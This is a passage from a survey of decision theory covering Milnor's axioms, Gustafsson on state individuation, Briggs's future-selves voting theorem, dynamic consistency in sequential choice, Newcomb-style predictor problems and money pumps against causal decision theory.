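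Column linearity and symmetry let us move a unit of value from one state to another without changing an option's rank. For example, subtracting 2 from both options in the first state turns a comparison of (3, 0, 0) with (2, 1, 0) into one of (1, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 0), which is a tie by symmetry. Another such move turns (2, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 1). So (3, 0, 0) ties with (1, 1, 1), and by the same method (0, 3, 3) ties with (2, 2, 2). Row adjunction lets us place all these options on one menu, and ordering makes the ties transitive. But (2, 2, 2) is better than (1, 1, 1) in every state, so strong domination rules out a tie between them.

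### Failures of the four rules

Minimax regret violates row adjunction. Start with A and B only:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 12 | not available | 10 |

Without C, A falls short by at most 4 and B by at most 6, so the rule picks A. Once C is available, the best outcome in state 2 is 12, and A falls short of it by 12. The rule now picks B. This also violates IIA, since adding C has made B permissible.

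A defender of minimax regret could reply that C shows what the chooser gives up by taking A. But adding C gives the chooser no information about which state obtains, and the payoffs of A and B are unchanged. Minimax regret does avoid one of benchmark theory's problems, because a dreadful option is not the best in any state and so cannot change the regrets of the other options.

Maximin violates column linearity, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls "bonus invariance". It prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0). Adding a bonus of 10 to both options in the second state turns them into (4, 14) and (10, 10), and maximin then prefers (10, 10). A cautious person may find this switch sensible, since the bonus removes the danger of ending up with nothing. Maximin's preference for (1, 1) over (0, 1,000,000) is harder to defend.

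Hurwicz's rule has the same problem with bonuses and also violates convexity. With equal weights, it scores (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0) at 3 each, but their even mixture, (3, 3, 0), at 1.5.

The Laplace rule depends on how the chooser divides up the possibilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives this example:

| | S1 | S2 | Average over two states | Average after splitting S2 in two |
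|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5 |

Splitting S2 according to an irrelevant fact, such as whether it is raining in a distant city, reverses the ranking. The economist Ken Binmore considers this a fatal objection to the rule.

### Which axiom to give up

A chooser who has probabilities can give up symmetry. If S1 is more probable than S2, the chooser has no reason to treat them alike, and splitting S2 divides its probability between the two parts. Expected value then satisfies the other nine axioms, so Milnor's result is a problem only for choosers who lack probabilities.

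For them, Gustafsson argues that column duplication has to go. His theorem doesn't use column linearity, which supporters of maximin reject anyway. It combines column duplication with row adjunction, transitivity, a form of symmetry that covers swapping two states, and the requirement to prefer an option that weakly dominates another. The proof needs one table, in which S2 has been split:

| | S1 | First part of S2 | Second part of S2 |
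|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, options 1 and 2 were (2, 1) and (1, 2), which tie by symmetry. Column duplication keeps them tied after the split, and row adjunction keeps them tied when option 3 is added. Options 2 and 3 also tie, because swapping S1 with the second part of S2 turns one into the other. Options 1 and 3 therefore tie by transitivity. But option 3 is better in the first part of S2 and never worse, so it should rank higher.

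Maximin avoids the contradiction by accepting the tie between options 1 and 3, since the worst outcome of each is 1. This seems hard to accept, because option 3 has an advantage over option 1 and no disadvantage. The natural repair, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. But leximin is sensitive to splitting too. It ties (2, 1) with (1, 2), yet after the split it prefers option 2 to option 1, because option 2's second-worst outcome is 2 and option 1's is 1.

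*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes a broader family of rules that weight outcomes by their rank from worst to best. Putting all the weight on the worst outcome yields maximin, and equal weights yield the Laplace rule. If every weight is positive, the rule satisfies weak dominance and Gustafsson's other conditions apart from column duplication, so by his theorem it must also be sensitive to splitting.

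One might object that symmetry tacitly assumes equal probabilities, since it treats S1 the same as a part of S2. Gustafsson answers that maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all satisfy symmetry, so their supporters cannot use this objection against him. Someone who accepts none of these rules could still say that a part of S2 should count for less than the whole, but they would already be giving states different weights, much as probabilities do.

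One can also avoid the result by treating (2, 1) and (1, 2) as incomparable instead of equally good. The proof then fails, because option 1 could be incomparable with option 2, and option 2 with option 3, even though option 3 is better than option 1. Gustafsson sees no basis for incomparability here, since each option's advantage over the other is the same size. This argument is persuasive if the chooser has reason to treat the two states alike, but less so if they have no idea how the states compare.

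If Gustafsson is right, the Laplace rule is no worse off than its rivals, but all of them need a principled way to count states. He considers treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. The principle has to cover all possible options because, if it covered only the available ones, adding an option could change the number of states and so the ranking of the others. But almost any fact could be the subject of a possible bet, so the number of states would probably become very large, as Gustafsson admits. If it became infinite, the Laplace rule could not be applied, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

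## Briggs's theorem: decision rules as votes among future selves

Arrow's theorem applies to a single person's decision if criteria or states take the place of voters. In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, Briggs instead treats the chooser's possible future selves as the voters. There is one future self for each option, who has learned that the chooser took that option. Briggs treats EDT, CDT and benchmark theory as different ways of counting these selves' votes, and argues that no way of counting them can satisfy two attractive conditions together.

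The Philosopher's Annual's *Introduction* describes the future selves in this election as candidates as well as voters, because which self comes to exist depends on the decision. The idea fits Jeffrey's advice that people choose on behalf of the person they expect to be after choosing.

### Three ways of counting the votes

Take the imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose that smoking gives pleasure worth 1 and cancer costs 100. The probability of cancer is 0.99 given that the chooser smokes and 0.01 given that they refrain. Each column below is one future self's ballot:

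| | Self who smokes | Self who refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −98 | 0 |
| Refrain | −99 | −1 |

The score that B's self gives to A is U(A | B), one of the conditional values used to test ratifiability. The three theories use these scores as follows:

- **EDT:** V(A) = U(A | A). An option's score is the one its own self gives it, and no other vote counts.
- **CDT:** U(A) = Σ P(B) × U(A | B). An option's score is its average across all the ballots, weighted by the option probabilities.
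- **Benchmark theory:** S(A) = U(A | A) − the average score on A's ballot. An option does well if its own self rates it above the other options. (This takes the benchmark to be the average value in each state.)

CDT's formula follows from its usual one because the unconditional probability of a state is the weighted average of its probabilities given each option.

Both selves prefer smoking by 1, so CDT recommends smoking whatever the weights are. Benchmark theory also recommends smoking, which it scores at 0.5, against −0.5 for refraining. EDT assigns −98 to smoking and −1 to refraining, so it recommends refraining. Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 3*, describes EDT as measuring an option's news value and CDT as measuring its use value. Refraining is better here only in news value.

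### A counterexample to each theory

Briggs thinks cases like this one count against EDT, and that Egan's cases count against CDT. In the Psychopath Button, the self who presses values pressing at −90, the self who refrains values it at 10, and both value refraining at 0. When the chooser's probability of pressing is 0.05, CDT favours pressing because the self who refrains has nearly all the voting power, although that self will not exist if the chooser presses. EDT and benchmark theory recommend refraining.

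In other cases, EDT and CDT seem right and benchmark theory wrong. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* gives an example in which you may press a red button, a green button or neither. In another room your duplicate faces the same choice, and you are confident that the two of you will choose alike. Treating that confidence as certainty gives these ballots:

| | Self who presses red | Self who presses green | Self who presses neither |
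|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Green | $5 | $5 | −$40 |
| Neither | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Average | $5 | $5 | −$10 |

EDT recommends red. Red is also the only ratifiable option, and CDT favours it unless you think you are at least 50% likely to press green. But benchmark theory scores red at $5, green at $0 and pressing neither button at $10, so it recommends pressing neither, which pays nothing. That option scores highest only because the future self who chooses it gives green such a low score. No option here dominates another, so Wedgwood cannot discard green as dominated.

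Briggs does not think such conflicts are common, and uses the "tickle defence" of EDT to argue that in most decisions all the future selves agree.

### Pareto and Self-Sovereignty

The counterexamples draw on two conditions:

- **Pareto:** if every future self likes A1 at least as well as A2, and some prefer A1, the chooser should prefer A1 to A2.
- **Self-Sovereignty:** the preference between A1 and A2 should depend only on what the chooser would believe and desire after taking A1 and what they would believe and desire after taking A2.

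EDT violates Pareto when it advises against smoking, since both selves would rather smoke. CDT violates Self-Sovereignty in the Psychopath Button case. If the probability of pressing rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the value of pressing falls from 5 to −10 and CDT's advice reverses, but the two ballots stay the same.

Self-Sovereignty therefore rules out unstable theories. It is also stronger than stability, because it allows only two ballots to affect any comparison, while a stable theory may use all of them. Pareto is likewise stronger than strict dominance. If one option has a better outcome in every state, every self prefers it, but the selves can also agree when neither option dominates the other.

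The two conditions conflict only when the menu has three or more options. With two options, graded ratifiability satisfies both by adding up one option's lead over the other on the two ballots.

### The proof

Suppose a host has put $100 in one of two boxes. The chooser can take box 1 (A1), take box 2 (A2), or pay $10 and get nothing (A3). Before placing the money, the host consulted an infallible predictor. If the predictor forecast A1 or A2, the host tossed a fair coin to choose the box. If the predictor forecast A3, the host put the money in box 1 in one version of the game and in box 2 in the other.

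| | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3, if the host favours box 1 | Self 3, if the host favours box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $50 | $50 | $100 | $0 |
| A2 | $50 | $50 | $0 | $100 |
| A3 | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

Selves 1 and 2 are indifferent between A1 and A2 in both versions. Self 3 prefers A1 when the host favours box 1 and A2 when the host favours box 2, so Pareto requires the chooser to share self 3's preference in each version. But selves 1 and 2 have the same desires and the same beliefs about where the money is in both versions. Self-Sovereignty therefore requires the chooser to have the same preference in both, so no theory can satisfy both conditions.

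Only beliefs about the states, such as which box holds the money, count in the proof. Self 1 also knows what the host would have done after a forecast of A3, which differs between the versions. If this knowledge counted, Self-Sovereignty would permit the reversal. But Self-Sovereignty would then rule out very little, because each self can usually work out what the others would believe.

EDT values A1 and A2 at $50 each and benchmark theory values them at $20 each, so both theories rank the two options as tied and violate Pareto. Let c be the chooser's probability for A3. When the host favours box 1, CDT values A1 at 50 + 50c dollars and A2 at 50 − 50c dollars. CDT satisfies Pareto as long as c is above zero, but the two values swap when the host favours box 2, so CDT violates Self-Sovereignty.

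### Requiring every self to have a preference

If we weaken Pareto so that it applies only when every self strictly prefers A1, the proof no longer rules out keeping both conditions, because selves 1 and 2 have no preference. But Gallow's Utility Cycle is a problem even for the weaker condition.

If the chooser can take only box A or box B, both selves value B at $70 more than A, so the weakened condition requires preferring B. Self-Sovereignty requires the same preference when all three boxes are available, since the selves who take A and B still have the same beliefs and desires. By the same reasoning, the chooser must prefer C to B and A to C, so the preferences form a cycle.

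The argument also works with all three boxes available throughout, so it does not depend on applying Self-Sovereignty across different menus, which might seem unfair. Suppose that whenever the chooser takes C, there is an 80% chance that the predictor forecast A and a 10% chance of each other forecast. C's self then values A at $0 and B at $70. All three selves prefer B to A, so the chooser must too. Going back to the original probabilities changes only the vote of C's self, which Self-Sovereignty excludes from the comparison of A with B, so the chooser must still prefer B. Similar changes to the other selves' beliefs produce the rest of the cycle.

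A theory can satisfy both the weakened condition and Self-Sovereignty if it accepts cyclic preferences, as Barnett's does. Anyone who wants transitive preferences has to give up one of the two.

### Votes for selves who will never exist

In the proof, self 3 has the deciding vote but will exist only if the chooser throws away $10. Every self ranks that option last, so a critic may fairly ask why self 3 should have any influence. Gallow made a similar point about the Three Doors case, where the chooser should treat the terrible option as out of the question. CDT reduces self 3's influence by giving unlikely selves little weight, but even a tiny weight is enough to break a tie.

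Letting only selves 1 and 2 vote on A1 and A2 would satisfy Self-Sovereignty but violate Pareto. The objection is therefore a reason to choose one of Briggs's conditions over the other, and it does not refute the theorem.

Nor does it excuse every violation of Pareto. In another case from *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, pressing neither button pays $60 whatever the duplicate does:

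| | Self who presses red | Self who presses green | Self who presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Average | $40 | $30 | $100 |

All three selves, including the one who presses green, would rather press neither button than press green. Without Wedgwood's restriction, however, benchmark theory recommends green, scoring it at −$30, red at −$35 and neither at −$40. The restriction removes green because pressing neither button dominates it. The post raises the question of what justifies removing an option that the theory's own principles rank first. Another strange result is that, with green excluded from the average, red scores −$27.50 and neither −$70, so the theory recommends red and the chooser gets $5 instead of $60.

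### Future selves with different desires

In a forum discussion of *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, one critic compares the approach to taking an addictive drug because one's future self will approve. Pettigrew (2018) gives a more realistic example in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer around age forty. If she waits three months, a child conceived then will face no such risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not want a different one. Her future self's approval seems a poor reason not to wait.

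Another participant replies that Briggs is mainly concerned with choices that change a person's beliefs, not their desires. In the examples above, the selves disagree only because each has learned about a different choice. They all want the same things, so their scores can be compared. Pettigrew, by contrast, wants to combine the values of past, present and future selves by a weighted average, and he needs a further argument that different selves' values can be compared.

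### Why cardinal values do not help

Some participants in the forum discussion hoped that cardinal values, which measure how much better one outcome is than another, would remove the conflict as they do in Arrow's theorem. In reply, one participant pointed out that Briggs's result also applies to choosers who have such values. Unlike Arrow's independence condition, Self-Sovereignty already allows the comparison to use every detail of the ballots of selves 1 and 2. Those selves value A1 and A2 at exactly $50 each, so only self 3's ballot favours either option. Measuring self 3's preference more precisely doesn't help, because Self-Sovereignty excludes that ballot from the comparison.

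Briggs's conditions distinguish CDT from an "evil" version that always picks the worst option, although the critic who raised the drug example complained that the theorem cannot do so. Both versions violate Self-Sovereignty for the same reason, but evil CDT also violates Pareto whenever all the selves agree.

### Choosing between the conditions

| Method | Pareto | Self-Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
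| EDT | Violates, even when every self has a strict preference | Satisfies |
| CDT | Satisfies if every option has some probability | Violates |
| Benchmark theory | Violates | Satisfies on a fixed menu |
| Barnett's pairwise comparison | Violates, but never when every self has a strict preference | Satisfies |

Self-Sovereignty is the less well supported of the two conditions. Its best defence is that anyone who takes A1 or A2 has not taken A3, so what they would have believed after taking A3 is irrelevant. But a chooser who is still deliberating has not ruled A3 out. Suppose they are 50% likely to take it and the host favours box 1. The probability that the money is in box 1 is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. They cannot affect where the money is, so a causalist will value A1 at $75 and A2 at $25. A defender of Self-Sovereignty can reply that A1's advantage disappears once the chooser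 takes box 1, because they then know that the forecast was not A3. This reply will convince people who want stable advice, but not orthodox causalists.

Another way to reject Self-Sovereignty, without accepting CDT's instability, is to give every future self an equal vote. This rule satisfies Pareto, and its advice does not depend on the option probabilities. Pressing the Psychopath Button is worth (−90 + 10)/2 = −40, so the rule recommends refraining. But the result depends on how finely one divides the options, much as the Laplace rule depends on how one divides the states. If the chooser has ten ways of refraining, such as sitting still or leaving the room, each adds a self who gives pressing a score of 10. Pressing is then worth (−90 + 100)/11, or about 0.9, and the rule recommends it. CDT avoids this problem because dividing an option also divides its probability.

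## Dynamic consistency

Dynamic consistency requires that a plan which is best at the start is still best to follow at each later step. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) quotes the philosopher Edward McClennen, who describes it as "consistency between planned choice and actual choice". When someone makes several choices in a row, their later selves have to carry out what the earlier ones planned. These later selves will all exist, whereas only one of the future selves in Briggs's election ever will.

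### Trees and plans

A decision tree sets out choices in sequence. At a choice node, the chooser picks a branch. At a natural node, an event outside the chooser's control, such as a coin toss, determines the branch, and the chooser learns the result. A plan specifies one move for every choice node that the chooser could reach by following it. The plan's continuation at a node is the part still to be carried out from there.

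Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, define dynamic consistency as the condition that if a plan is permissible at one node, and following it can lead to a later node, then the plan's continuation is permissible at the later node.

Under this definition, a plan that was impermissible at the start can become permissible later. Suppose a career in law and a career in music are incomparable. Someone can accept a law job today, or wait and choose between music and a slightly worse-paid law job. Planning to wait and then take the worse-paid law job is impermissible, because today's law job is better. But once today's offer has gone, taking the worse-paid job may be permissible, since music is not better.

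### One game, three kinds of chooser

Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility starts with the value of an option's worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the increase in value multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak discusses Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². If we measure value in dollars, Rhoda values an 80% chance of $50, with nothing otherwise, at 0.64 × $50 = $32, which is less than its ordinary expected value of $40.

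Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin. On heads, Rhoda gets $30. On tails, she gets her choice of $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $50. She can choose now or wait until she has seen how the coin lands. If she waits, she gets an extra $1 whatever happens.

| Plan | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Decide now on the sure amount | $30.00 | $30 |
| Decide now on the gamble | $27.50 | $32 |
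| Wait, then take the sure amount | $31.00 | $31 |
| Wait, then gamble | $28.50 | $33 |

The $27.50 comes from a 90% chance of at least $30 and a 40% chance of $50: 0.81 × $30 + 0.16 × $20. Before the toss, Rhoda prefers the sure amount, but after tails she prefers the gamble. What she does depends on how she deals with this reversal:

- **A naive chooser** follows whichever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether she will stick to it. Naive Rhoda waits, intending to take the sure amount, and then gambles if the coin lands tails. She ends up following a plan she valued at $28.50, although she could have had $30 by deciding at the start.
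- **A sophisticated chooser** predicts her later choices and works backward from them. Sophisticated Rhoda sees that waiting would lead to the gamble, so she decides now and gets $30.
- **A resolute chooser** picks a plan and sticks to it. Resolute Rhoda waits and takes $31 on tails, even though she then values the gamble at $33.

Someone who maximises ordinary expected value prefers the gamble both before the toss ($35 to $30) and after tails ($40 to $30), so they wait and then gamble under all three approaches.

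### Hammond's argument

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that judging plans only by their consequences, at every point of every decision tree, leads to expected utility theory. The main step is to derive the independence axiom, a counterpart of the sure-thing principle for lotteries with known chances. The axiom says that someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same chances. Rhoda violates the axiom because she prefers the gamble to $30 for certain, but does not prefer a 50% chance of the gamble and a 50% chance of $30 to $30 for certain.

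McClennen's analysis helps to separate the argument's premises:

| Premise | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Every tree | The theory applies to every finite decision tree |
| Only outcomes matter | Choosing a plan is equivalent to choosing, all at once, the lottery over outcomes that the plan produces |
| Fresh start | At any node, the chooser picks what they would pick if the rest of the tree were the whole problem |
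| Dynamic consistency | A plan that is permissible at the start remains permissible at each node it leads to |

Suppose a chooser prefers A to B and faces a decision tree in which a coin toss leads either to C or to a choice between A and B. By the fresh-start premise, a chooser who reaches that choice must pick A. If the plan to pick B had been permissible at the start, dynamic consistency would make picking B permissible at that choice too, which it isn't. So if any plan was permissible at the start, it was the plan to pick A. Since only outcomes matter, the chooser must prefer the lottery between A and C to the one between B and C. The same argument works for any A, B and C and any probabilities, which gives the independence axiom. Hammond also derived a complete and transitive ranking, and adding a continuity condition then yields expected utility theory.

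Naive Rhoda violates dynamic consistency. Sophisticated Rhoda violates the premise that only outcomes matter, because she would take $31 for certain if someone offered it outright, but she won't choose the plan that produces it. Resolute Rhoda violates the fresh-start premise, which McClennen and the economist Mark Machina reject.

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright. Suppose the daughter wins the toss. If the mother now chose without regard to that toss, she would prefer to toss again, and she would keep tossing forever. Instead she gives her daughter the treat, because her son has already had his chance.

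A defender of Hammond can reply that winning a treat in a fair toss is a different outcome from being given it. As Schwarz notes, describing outcomes this finely removes the apparent violations of expected utility theory. But that reply fits Rhoda's case less easily, since fairness is not at issue and she cares only about money. It is hard to see why a risk she no longer faces should matter to her after tails. McClennen answers that resolute people do better by their own standards, and here resolute Rhoda does get $1 more than sophisticated Rhoda.

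The fresh-start premise is easy to assume without noticing. Huttegger and Rothfus consider someone who loses faith in a plan halfway through but regains it in time to finish. They think this person can still be criticized, because we could cut off the first part of the decision tree and treat the halfway point as the start. But a resolute chooser need not accept that the tree can be cut this way.

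### Briggs and Buchak on dominated plans

Briggs objects that sophisticated Rhoda follows a dominated plan. In every state, deciding now on the sure amount pays $30, while waiting and then taking it pays $31. Rhoda can take each step of the better plan, so Briggs considers it available to her even though she can't carry out the whole plan at any single time.

Buchak accepts that choosing a dominated plan is irrational if a better one is available, and therefore that naive Rhoda is irrational. But Buchak argues that, on the view of agency that supports sophisticated choice, an option is available only if the chooser can take it at a particular time. Before the toss, Rhoda can choose to wait, but she can't choose what she will do after tails. She can influence her later self only as she might influence another person, for example by changing the incentives.

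On this view, the case is like a game between two people. Each cell gives the value of the result to the earlier Rhoda, before the toss, and to the later one, after tails:

| | Later Rhoda takes the sure amount | Later Rhoda gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Rhoda waits | $31 and $31 | $28.50 and $33 |
| Earlier Rhoda decides now on the sure amount | $30 and $30 | $30 and $30 |

If the earlier Rhoda waits, the later one will gamble, so the earlier one decides now. Both would be better off with $31. When two people get a result like this, most theorists think they are unlucky but not irrational, since each has done as well as possible given what the other would do. Buchak thinks the same of the two Rhodas.

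Someone who finds this too lenient may think that the agent is the person who exists over time. But then the agent can choose whole plans, and so should be resolute and collect the $31. Buchak concludes that either view leaves risk-weighted theory intact, and suggests that resolute choice may be better if the stages of one life have a unity that separate people lack. Buchak concedes, however, that followers of the theory cannot both accept sophisticated choice and hold that norms of rationality apply to the person over time.

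The philosopher David Gauthier doubts the comparison with two people, because we should always take other people's concerns seriously, but our own past concerns can stop mattering once we no longer hold them. He therefore favours sophisticated choice in most cases, and resolute choice only where the sophisticated plan would be worse all round, as it is here.

Buchak's reply answers the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't remove the disadvantages of the reversal. Sophisticated Rhoda gives up $1 for certain, and resolute Rhoda takes $31 when she values the alternative at $33. An expected value maximiser has neither disadvantage in this game.

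### When a predictor acts between plan and choice

EDT and CDT both use ordinary expected values, but they too can be dynamically inconsistent when a predictor is involved. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates how to score a gamble from what to suppose when considering an option. Rhoda's reversal comes from how she scores gambles, while the reversals below come from what EDT and CDT agents suppose.

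Suppose a chooser makes a plan before Newcomb's 90% reliable predictor examines them, and the plan helps to cause the forecast. For that reason, the best plan under CDT, as under EDT, is to take one box. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the best choice under CDT is to abandon the plan and take both boxes, unless the chooser has bound themselves to the plan.

A chooser who follows EDT sticks to the plan if they can't see whether the million is there. But in another version of the case, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor leaves the million only if it predicts that the chooser would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. A chooser who sees no million will take the $1,000 in any case.

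| Plan for when the million is there | If the million is there | If it is not | Value before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 |

Before the forecast, EDT and CDT both prefer the plan to take one box. But once the chooser sees the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it is missing, so both theories recommend taking both. Schwarz reports that many undergraduates who favour one-boxing in the ordinary problem came to agree that their reasoning also supports one-boxing when the million is visible. They reasoned that committing to one box makes the million likely, so they were not following EDT.

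Whatever theory they follow, a chooser cannot always both carry out the plan that was best at the start and choose what is best given their present information. The best plan here requires the chooser to take $1,000,000 when they can see that $1,001,000 is available. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) shows that the assumptions about belief that make EDT and CDT dynamically inconsistent do the same for every theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates.

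FDT recommends following the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares write that its followers don't need to bind themselves in advance, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot. Following the plan is harder to defend when the predictor makes a mistake. Suppose the predictor leaves the million only if it forecasts that the chooser would refuse the $1,000 even on seeing that the other box is empty. Planning to refuse the $1,000 in that case, and to take everything if the million is there, has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,001,000 = $900,900. But one time in ten, the predictor will be wrong, and a person who follows this plan will see an empty box, refuse the $1,000 and get nothing. Weatherson thinks that known mistakes by a usually reliable predictor are a problem for theories of this kind.

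A causalist can borrow Buchak's reply and say that the plan to take one box was never available to an agent who could not bind herself to it. This reply would not help in a problem where the agent makes every choice after the prediction. Schwarz distinguishes plans that are rational to choose from plans that are rational to carry out, and finds that the two differ under an attractive form of CDT in a variant of Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem.

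In a simple version, the opaque box holds $100 or nothing, and the transparent one holds $10. After taking one box or both, but before looking inside, the chooser must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Forecast was one box | Forecast was both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
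| One box, then bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, then bet it was right | $35 | $35 |
| Both boxes, then bet it was wrong | $185 | −$15 |

The fourth plan is $60 better than the first in both states, and the second is $40 better than the third. So whatever the chooser believes about the forecast, CDT's best plan ends with a bet that it was wrong. But once they have taken the boxes, they are 90% sure that the forecast was right. Betting that it was right is now worth 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75 = $15, and betting that it was wrong is worth −$15, so CDT recommends the opposite bet to the one they planned.

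### Theories that evaluate whole plans

One response to these reversals is to apply EDT or CDT to whole plans. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes two versions of EDT for sequences of choices. One treats only the next act as evidence, and the other treats the chooser's whole future policy as evidence. The corresponding versions of CDT always agree, because intervening on future acts provides no extra evidence about what will happen before them. Even when it uses the whole policy, EDT still abandons its plan in the transparent case, because the chooser already knows at the moment of choice that the million is there.

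Huttegger and Rothfus make EDT consistent by changing how it values the original plan. EDT assigns values to propositions, so it needs a proposition to represent each plan. Rothfus had shown that EDT is dynamically inconsistent if a plan is treated as the claim that one of its possible endings will occur. This happens with the transparent boxes because the plan to take one box is evidence that the million is there. That plan therefore scores higher, even though planning to take both is at least as good as planning to take one whether or not the million is there.

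Huttegger and Rothfus instead read a plan as a set of "if" statements that satisfy two conditions. Under the Indicative Property, "if X, do A" is at least as good as "if X, do B" exactly when X together with A is at least as good as X together with B. Under Additivity, when exactly one of the "if" clauses will turn out true, the value of the plan is the sum of the values of its statements. The best plan must then contain the best response to each possible piece of news, and that response is still best when the news arrives. Huttegger and Rothfus prove that EDT is dynamically consistent on this reading.

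One defence of dynamic consistency uses the case of a job applicant with very low self-esteem. The applicant is sure that a prestigious law firm won't offer them a job, and would take an offer as a sign that the job was less grand than it seemed. It makes sense for them to plan to decline, because a plan should cover what to do if the offer arrives and they have learned all they would from it.

In the transparent case, though, the two conditions imply that the chooser should plan from the start to take both boxes. The plan matches the later choice, but people who plan this way average $101,000 instead of $900,100. EDT becomes consistent here by leaving out the evidence that a plan gives about the forecast, which is the kind of evidence that leads it to recommend one-boxing in the ordinary problem.

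Causal decision theorists usually evaluate present acts as things to choose but treat future acts more like facts to predict. Jack Spencer used this difference to construct a sequence of choices in which CDT violates a condition he calls the Guaranteed Principle. *A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus 2022) removes the difference by evaluating present and future acts in the same way. The resulting theory satisfies the principle in Spencer's case, but Rothfus shows that it can still violate the principle in other cases.

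A case from Schwarz's blog shows a drawback of evaluating whole plans. The left door leads to a room with $7 in a transparent box. The right door leads to a room with a black box and a white box, where the chooser must take one. A psychologist has predicted which box the chooser would take there, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. Suppose the chooser trusts the psychologist completely but has no idea which box they would take. Going right and taking the black box is then worth $5 as a plan, as is going right and taking the white box, so the best plan is to go left for $7. But the chooser can be certain that if they went right, they would take the box with the $10.

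## Money pumps and expected losses

Sophisticated Rhoda gives up $1 because she cannot rely on her later self to follow the better plan. When a decision theory leads to predictable losses like hers, someone who knows that a chooser follows the theory can design offers that take the chooser's money. Many philosophers count this exploitability against a theory, and there are examples of it for both CDT and EDT.

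### Sure losses, average losses and informed bookies

A money pump is a series of trades that someone accepts one by one, ending up with what they started with but less money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, owns A, and will pay $1 to swap what they have for something they prefer. They swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and end up with A again and $3 less. The $60 switching fee in the Utility Cycle exploits the same kind of preferences.

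A Dutch book is a set of bets that a chooser accepts even though together they lose money whatever happens. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and also 60% confident of no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and collect $1. In a diachronic Dutch book, the chooser accepts the bets at different times.

Some schemes make a CDT agent lose money only on average. These are weaker evidence against CDT, because working out an average requires probabilities, and defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about which probabilities to use. What the bookie knows also matters. A bookie who has already seen the end of a race can take money from anyone, so losing to that bookie doesn't show that a bettor is irrational.

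### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A risk-neutral buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and both of them think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. After subtracting the price, the buyer's results are:

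| | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At least one box holds money in every state. The buyer's probabilities that box 1 is full and that box 2 is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. CDT values that box at $1.50 or more, which is at least $0.50 above its $1 price, so CDT requires a purchase. But whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted it and left it empty. Buyers therefore average 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

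The seller seems to have an unfair advantage, because she knows what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer remove it by having a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over closed. The seller then knows no more about their contents than the buyer does.

The scheme also works with much less accurate predictions. Someone who follows CDT will take one of the two boxes, so even a random guess is right half the time. If the seller is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she profits on average by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 51% accuracy, for example, she could use $2.02, so that CDT values at least one box at $1.01 or more, but buyers collect only about $0.99 on average. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, out of about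 2.2 million.

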